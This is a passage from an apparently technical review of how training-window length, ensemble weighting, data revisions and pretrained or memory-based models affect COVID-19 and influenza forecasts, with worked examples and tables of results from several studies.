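In *Supplementary Information for Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues repeated the analysis with finalized data, with a different way of averaging the scores, with states instead of hospital regions, and with random noise in place of the extra inputs. They also broke down the errors by date and region. All these checks kept the 21-day window, so they can't show whether 10 or 60 days would have been better.

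The state-level check is the most useful for judging pooling because fifty states give only about 1,050 rows, a sixth as many as the hospital regions. The autoregression was competitive with the best models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many teams for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). At short horizons it beat the Hub's combined forecast. A four-coefficient model therefore doesn't seem to need 6,000 rows, although state case rates are also less noisy than regional ones. The test ended in December 2020, so it doesn't cover the Delta or Omicron waves.

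Tibshirani's 14-day window gave smaller improvements. Between May and August 2020, its median error was 96% of the error from repeating the latest case rate for forecasts 7 days ahead, and 100% for forecasts 14 days ahead. McDonald and colleagues' models, some with extra inputs, beat a similar benchmark by up to about 20% in weighted interval score. The two studies used different places, dates and scores, so the gap is not evidence that a 21-day window is better than a 14-day one.

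### Training windows for ensemble weights

A forecaster who combines several models into an ensemble faces the same choice of window if the models' past scores determine their weights, as they did in the Ontario combination method. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, studied this choice for the Forecast Hub, which published weekly forecasts for each state one to four weeks ahead. In their main method, the weight on model m is

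wₘ = exp(−θsₘ) / Σⱼ exp(−θsⱼ)

where sₘ is the model's WIS over the training window, relative to a baseline that repeats the latest count. Every week they chose the θ that would have given the ensemble the lowest WIS over the same window. If θ is 0, all models get equal weight. If θ is 5 and three models score 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%.

The ensemble forecast was the weighted median of the models' forecasts. Ray and colleagues preferred medians to means because software errors and faulty data sometimes led teams to submit absurd forecasts. They compared this ensemble with the unweighted median of all the forecasts, which requires no training and so no window.

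They used forecasts made before May 2021 and trained the weights on the last 4, 8 or 12 weeks, or on all earlier forecasts. They saw "perhaps a slight indication" that 8 to 12 weeks was best, but wrote that "this signal is not strong". They show the scores for each width only in graphs. For deaths, the weighted median had the lowest average WIS of the six combination methods they compared at every width, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of window.

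A four-week training window may be too short because it contains only one week of four-week-ahead forecasts that can already be scored. Ray and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using the same weights for all horizons. When they tried separate weights for each horizon, forecasts improved slightly at one and two weeks and got slightly worse at three and four. The losses at the longer horizons were smaller with a longer training window.

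They then fixed the window at 12 weeks and the number of models at ten, and tested the method on new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022. For deaths, the trained ensemble beat the untrained median. For cases, its average WIS was about 2,387 higher than the untrained median's, and the average WIS of a trained ensemble that used a weighted mean was about 2,005 higher. WIS has the same units as the counts, so the very high counts during Omicron probably account for much of the difference. In Europe, the trained ensembles did worse for both cases and deaths. Many European teams covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best models often left few forecasts for each country.

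The trained ensemble failed on cases because the best model kept changing. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. A few weeks later, it was still predicting growth as the wave faded and had the worst score. Its weight in the ensemble rose just as its forecasts went wrong. The same thing happened with another model in the Omicron wave.

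A shorter window would have increased the weight on Karlen-pypm sooner, but it would still have reacted after the fact. Ray and colleagues calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight and found only a weak correlation between one week's weights and the next week's, so no training window is likely to work well. For deaths, a few models were consistently good, so past scores were a better guide.

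In a January 2022 test, capping the weight of any single model at about 20% or 30% cut the average WIS for case forecasts considerably, mostly near the peaks of waves, and the Hub adopted a 30% cap. The same forecasts were used to choose the cap and to measure the gain, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

### Ten days of calibration against 30 to 80

Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, varied the training window of the models themselves, which they call the calibration window. They used daily national case counts from three US waves between June 2020 and October 2021. Their ten models fall into three families:

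- compartmental models (SIR and SEIR, which adds people who are infected but not yet infectious)
- growth curves that level off (generalized logistic, Gompertz and Richards)
- simple time-series models (ARIMA, a random walk with drift, two kinds of exponential smoothing, and exponential growth)

The fixed design used a 10-day training window that moved forward through each wave, with forecasts 5 and 10 days ahead. The growing design kept the same starting date and lengthened the window from 30 to 80 days in steps of 10, with forecasts 10 and 30 days ahead. Only the 10-day horizon appears in both. An average over all horizons would mix 5-day forecasts from short windows with 30-day forecasts from long ones, so it could not show which window length is best.

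Even at 10 days, the forecast dates may differ. If both designs start on the same day of a wave, the fixed windows end on days 10 to 60 and the growing windows on days 30 to 80, so only four of the six dates coincide, and the long windows are tested more often late in the wave.

The model families should gain different amounts from longer calibration. The SEIR equations have five unknowns, four rates and the initial number of infections, which ten daily counts can barely determine. The growth curves also need a long record, because their final size is hard to estimate before growth slows. Exponential growth and the random walk with drift should gain least, since each has a single growth rate, and an 80-day window that spans a peak would average the rise with the decline. Exponential smoothing already discounts old data, so adding more should make little difference.

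Any gain from a longer window could come partly from the weekly reporting cycle, which distorts a ten-day window more, whether or not transmission has changed.

Karami and colleagues also compared ways of combining the ten models. Three of their methods come from "multi-armed bandit" problems, in which a gambler has to choose between slot machines while learning which pays best. These methods give more weight to models with low recent errors but keep some weight on the others in case conditions change. Versions of two of them had the lowest average WIS over all waves, windows and horizons, though equal weights and weights inversely proportional to WIS were competitive. On average, the 95% intervals contained fewer than 95% of the outcomes.

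The weights depend on errors during the calibration period, which also supplied the models' training data. A flexible model can therefore get a high weight by fitting the noise in ten days of data. Ray and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their weights on errors in forecasts made before the outcomes were known.

### Why the newest data are the least reliable

Karami and colleagues used finalized counts and acknowledge that revisions could have affected their models and weights in real time. Revisions are a particular problem for short windows, because a larger share of their data is new and incomplete.

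*Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) measured reporting delays in epidemic data. In Massachusetts, more than 90% of confirmed cases were reported within 7 days, while COVID-19 insurance claims in the northeastern states examined took about 60 days to reach 90%. Counts usually rise as late reports arrive, but percentages, such as the share of positive tests, can rise or fall because positive tests and total tests are reported at different speeds.

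The growth-rate model shows the effect on a forecast. If today's count is only a fraction f complete and the earlier counts are final, a w-day window misestimates the daily growth rate by log(f)/w. The forecast also starts from a count that is too low. Together, these errors multiply an h-day forecast by

f^(1 + h/w)

If today's count is 80% complete, a seven-day-ahead forecast is 36% too low with a 7-day window, 24% too low with a 28-day window, and 21% too low with the 207-day history. A week after the jump in the worked example, the 7-day window would predict about 1,040 cases instead of 1,632, so the forecast would show almost none of the growth.

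Pooling limits the effect of one region's reporting errors on the coefficients, but that region's forecast still starts from the erroneous count. In autumn 2020, the reported case rate around Charlotte, North Carolina, contained a false spike until it was corrected on 19 October. The spike would have had little influence on coefficients fitted to 306 regions, but Charlotte's forecasts still used the inflated rate as an input.

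When McDonald and colleagues switched to finalized data, scores improved most for 7-day forecasts and less at longer horizons, which depend less on the latest counts. One measure based on insurance claims improved the forecasts with finalized data but not in real time, probably because the training rows contained nearly complete claims from weeks earlier, while the forecasts used the latest, incomplete claims.

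A forecaster can leave out the latest few days of data, which delays the response to a new wave, or predict their final values. Tang and colleagues' method, Delphi-RF, predicts the final values with a quantile regression, which needs its own training window. They fitted it separately for each location because revision patterns vary between places. Without pooling, a three-week window would provide only 21 rows at each reporting delay for a model with 11 coefficients, so they tried windows of 180 and 365 days.

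The table gives the average WIS on the log scale, where 0.12 corresponds to an error of roughly 13%.

| Data | Days after the event | Latest report, uncorrected | 180-day window | 365-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts cases | 1 | 2.56 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Insurance claims, number | 0 | not stated | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Insurance claims, number | 14 | above 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Insurance claims, COVID-19 share | 0 | above 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
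| Antigen tests, positive share | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Correcting the data mattered far more than the width of the window. The longer window was slightly better for claims and antigen tests, and the shorter one for Massachusetts cases. However, the Massachusetts data began in January 2021, so the 365-day window could not fill until mid-January 2022 and behaved like an expanding window for more than half of the test period. Tang and colleagues consider the two widths similar overall, but found that a longer window can help where revision patterns are stable and can hurt after those patterns change.

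Delphi-RF also gives more weight to past days when the level and weekly trend of the data resembled today's, much like the recession weights that Artemova and colleagues tested. But it still made larger errors during the Omicron wave, when reporting systems were overloaded and revision patterns changed abruptly.

Shortening the window could not have solved this problem, because the model can be trained only on days whose final values are known. Tang and colleagues treated values as final after 14 days for Massachusetts cases, 45 for antigen tests and 60 for insurance claims. They also refitted the claims model only every 30 days, so its newest training data were 60 to 90 days old. The 180-day and 365-day windows end on the same date, and neither could include the first weeks of Omicron until the wave was well under way.

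## Pretrained models: long history with a separate way to adapt

A regression's coefficients can't reflect a new variant until data from that variant's wave enter the training window. A pretrained model can respond sooner. Its developers estimate the parameters from a long or varied record and then leave them fixed, so new data change the forecast only as inputs. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting when the developers have never fitted the model to the target series.

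### Training data, context and memory

Past data can enter such a forecast in three places.

| Past data | Effect on the forecast | Closest part of a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Fix the model's parameters | Training window, but covering many series and never moving |
| Context | Recent values, often hundreds, that the model takes as inputs | Look-back window, and partly the training window |
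| Memory | Stored past cases, a few of which the system adds to the inputs | Training rows, but picked by similarity as well as by date |

A pretrained model has to infer from its inputs what kind of series it is forecasting, so its context partly serves the same purpose as a training window. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, simulated 1,000 series in which each value depended on the previous two. A network trained on a single series came close to the best possible accuracy with two inputs, while one network shared by all the series needed far more.

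They also gave two released models 24 recent values plus an older stretch of the same series that ended two weeks earlier. On most of the four datasets, which covered traffic, energy and climate, lengthening the older stretch helped about as much as lengthening an unbroken input. The older stretch probably helped by showing the models what kind of series they were forecasting. Butera and colleagues note that this works only if the process has not changed abruptly. After a new variant arrives, a long context can lead a model to infer the wrong process.

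The worked example shows what pretraining can add to a short window. Suppose a model has learned from many past epidemics that growth rates vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ = 0.05. The best estimate from the last w days is then their average growth multiplied by

wτ²/(wτ² + σ²)

which is 0.64 for a week of data with σ = 0.10. The table gives the mean squared error of a seven-day forecast on the log scale when all seven days come from after the jump.

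| True growth rate | 7-day window alone | 7-day window with the learned range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| +0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| +0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Pretraining on a long history makes forecasts from a short window less noisy without adding stale days to the window, but it makes them worse if the new wave grows much faster than the earlier ones. Training on simulated epidemics is one way to widen the range of outbreaks a model learns from. According to *Reservoir* (2026), public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis, a forecasting model trained entirely on simulations.

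### Twenty years of influenza data

In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining and refitting on the weekly share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness in ten US regions, forecasting one to four weeks ahead.

The best version of Chronos, a general pretrained model not fitted to influenza, had an average squared error of 0.683, compared with 0.962 for ARIMA and 0.439 for PatchTST, a neural network trained only on the influenza series. Pretraining PatchTST on M4, a collection of about 100,000 series from many fields, lowered its error to 0.415. Pretraining it on influenza hospital admissions lowered the error to 0.412, but those data cover only about the last three seasons, which probably overlap the test period.

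Refitting PatchTST on the full history every 10 steps instead of every 200 reduced its error by a similar amount, from 0.439 to 0.422. The gain came from forecasts two to four weeks ahead, and there was none at one week.

They trained another network on either 3 or 20 years of data and tested both versions on the last six months. The longer history cut the average error from 0.583 to 0.428, but the three-year version had a lower error one week ahead (0.077 against 0.099). This is a single six-month test, but it suggests that the best length of history can depend on the forecast horizon.

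*TERN* (2026), another influenza forecaster, is trained on many seasons and adapts only one number to recent data. In one version, it mixes its forecast with the value from 52 weeks earlier, using the weight that would have given the lowest error over the last 12 forecasts with known outcomes. A 12-forecast window is less risky here than in a regression because the model estimates only one weight from it.

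### EpiEvolve and four variant changes

*EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on a series with several regime changes. The system forecasts whether COVID-19 hospitalisations in each of the 50 US states will fall substantially, fall moderately, stay stable, rise moderately or rise substantially in the next week. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-14B, on data up to 31 May 2021, then ran it for 81 weeks, from 7 June 2021 to 19 December 2022, without changing its parameters. Its inputs include recent trends, vaccination, policy text and reports on variants.

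Each week the system does the following:

1. It retrieves the eight stored cases most similar to the state's current situation. Cases from an earlier variant period count half as much.
2. It adds these cases, and any rules that match, to the model's input and makes the forecast.
3. Once the outcomes arrive, it writes a one-sentence lesson about each forecast and stores it.
4. Every four weeks, it turns recurring lessons into rules.
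5. It starts a new period if errors are unusually high or if surveillance names a new dominant variant.

In Florida in mid-June 2022, for example, four of the previous five weeks had been stable, and the model without memory forecast another stable week. The system retrieved Florida's rise at the start of BA.1 and a rise in Georgia the week before, and correctly forecast a moderate increase.

The table gives the share of correct forecasts in each variant period and the recovery time after a change of variant.

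| Method | Delta and earlier | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | All weeks | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.587 | 0.713 | 0.642 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.561 | 5 weeks |
| Periodic fine-tuning | 0.587 | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.460 | 0.490 | 0.566 | 5 weeks |
| Retrieved cases only | 0.602 | 0.718 | 0.663 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.591 | 4 weeks |
| EpiEvolve | 0.624 | 0.751 | 0.687 | 0.563 | 0.582 | 0.629 | 2 weeks |

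Out of 4,050 forecasts, EpiEvolve got about 275 more right than the frozen model. Its lead was largest in the BA.5 and BQ.1 periods, which were furthest from the fine-tuning data. Periodic fine-tuning added only about 20 correct forecasts, but this was a weak test of retraining. Each week brought only 50 new outcomes for a model with about 14 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues do not say how much past data each update used, and they did not test a model refitted on the full history.

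The recovery times are less informative than they look. Lu and colleagues count the weeks until a method's accuracy first reaches its own average for the later part of the new period, so a model that settles at low accuracy has a low target. With 50 forecasts a week, accuracy also varies by about seven percentage points by chance, and by more if neighbouring states tend to be wrong together. The recovery times are averages over only four changes.

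The outside benchmark was the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecast, which was 32.5% accurate. Always answering "stable" would have been right 29% of the time. In the BA.5 period the Hub's accuracy was 13.9%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes, probably because its numerical forecasts were converted into classes. The comparison is therefore not evidence that EpiEvolve forecasts better than the Hub.

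Lu and colleagues' default settings scored highest on the test weeks in every comparison of settings, which suggests that the team may have used those weeks to choose them. The alternatives still scored at least 0.612, so choosing the settings this way can explain only a small part of the lead.

The larger problem is that Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its pretraining text could include accounts of every wave in the test. The variant names in the input could help it use them. The frozen model had the same advantage, so the gap between their scores is more trustworthy than either score alone.

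### Giving a model the date of the change

In EpiEvolve, the name of a new variant is a sign that conditions may have changed. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, measured how much a pretrained model gains from the exact date of a change. They took infectious disease data from Thailand for 1980 to 2021 and cut out episodes of 30 time steps around government policy changes. For each test episode, they gave the model the episode so far and the other episodes as examples, without retraining it.

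One version of the model did not have the date of the change, while two others had it in different numerical forms. All three forecast the next three steps. Adding the date cut the mean absolute error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. The advantage shrank afterwards, as the model could infer the new conditions from recent values.

The same pattern appeared in simulated regressions whose coefficients changed at one date. Dudley and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of information about the date:

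- With the date in advance, the error rose only to the level expected when there are no data yet on the new coefficients.
- With the date only after the change, the first forecast was badly wrong, but the next was as good as if the network had had the date all along.
- Without the date, the network needed several more observations to recover. It was also less accurate before the change, because it had to allow for a change that might already have happened.

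This matches the statistics of an unknown break date. If the date is known, the best method fits the regression using only the later data and any prior knowledge of likely coefficients. If the date is unknown, the best method under squared error fits the regression for every possible date and averages the forecasts, weighting each date by how well it explains the data. As observations accumulate, the weight concentrates on the true date and the two methods converge. The networks came close to both benchmarks.

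In the worked example, the full-history forecast has a squared error of 0.56 on the day of the jump. A forecaster who knew that the old growth rate had ended, but not what would replace it, could use the average growth rate of past epidemics. If that average is zero, the error is 0.31. A forecaster who also knew that cases would grow could use the average of the positive rates in the learned range, 0.04, which would reduce the error to 0.11. Knowing the direction can therefore make a forecast much more accurate. Dudley and colleagues gave the direction to every version of their model, so the 25% is the gain from adding the date to a forecast that already has the direction.

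Nobody knows in advance when a variant will arrive, whereas a government knows the date of its own policy change. The date of first detection is a poor substitute for advance knowledge. In Cyprus, laboratories found Omicron about three weeks before it became dominant, and a forecaster who dropped the old data at first detection would have had almost no data left. The variant names in EpiEvolve's input are closer to the second case in the simulations, where the information comes after the change.

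The Thai test was also easier than live forecasting in one respect. For each test episode, the model used all the other episodes as examples, including later ones, so it could draw on policy changes that had not yet happened.

### Retraining every eight steps

In *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) tested frequent retraining without pretraining. They compared 14 methods on 11 epidemic datasets, nine daily and two weekly. Eleven methods were neural networks that also used data from neighbouring regions. The other three were ARIMA, a linear model called DLinear, and a baseline that repeats the last observed value. The look-back window was 12 observations. Every eight steps, they refitted each model from scratch on the latest 100 observations, which is a sliding window of about 14 weeks for daily data and almost two years for weekly data.

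Every fitted method beat the baseline of repeating the last value in fewer than half of its forecasts. During outbreaks, when this baseline should do badly, all but two methods still did significantly worse than it. They forecast far too few cases.

The setup may be part of the reason. Lyu and colleagues trained the networks on the oldest 80 observations of each window and kept the newest 20 for validation. Unless they refitted the networks on the whole window afterwards, the newest training data were 20 to 27 steps old at each forecast. At a growth rate of 0.07, cases quadruple in 20 days. The study's ARIMA had a single lag, like the one in Cyprus, so its forecasts tend to drift back towards the average when cases are high.

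They then reran five datasets with 200 observations instead of 100, including two from outside the main benchmark. They report only the best method for each dataset, and that method was the same at both lengths.

| Dataset | Best method | Error, 100 observations | Error, 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 cases, daily | DLinear | 0.914 | 0.818 |
| US influenza-like illness, weekly | Graph neural network | 0.824 | 0.811 |
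| US COVID-19 hospital admissions, daily | ARIMA | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Italian COVID-19 cases, daily | Last value | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| US RSV hospitalisation rates, weekly | Network found by an AI search | 0.687 | 0.711 |

The longer window cut the error for US cases by about 10%, and the other differences were small. The Italian result is uninformative because repeating the last value involves no training. Lyu and colleagues compared only two window lengths, which is too few to find the best one, and did not test an expanding window.

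### The missing sliding-window regression

None of these studies compared an adaptive pretrained model with a plain regression refitted on a sliding window. EpiEvolve's competitors were language models and the converted Hub forecast, and the Thai study compared versions of one pretrained model. SpatialEpiBench included sliding-window regressions but no pretrained models. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two pretrained models with simpler methods on 40 epidemic datasets. But each dataset had a fixed forecast origin, so the test can't show how any method recovers after a change.

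The missing comparison would be easy to run on EpiEvolve's data. Pooling the 50 states gives 400 training rows from eight weeks, more than enough to fit an autoregression with four coefficients. A researcher could refit it every week on the last 4, 8 or 26 weeks and on the full history, then convert its forecasts into the same five classes. The comparison should also include a baseline that repeats last week's class, which Lu and colleagues do not report.

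Fair test dates are harder to find. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) points out that only data recorded after a model's release are certain to be absent from its training. Related series can leak information too, so a model pretrained on German case counts from January 2022 has indirectly seen the Omicron wave in Austria. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls for test periods that start after pretraining ends, and says the size of this indirect effect is largely unknown. A clean test of a model released in 2025 would need either a wave that came after its release or a copy of the model pretrained only on pre-Omicron data.
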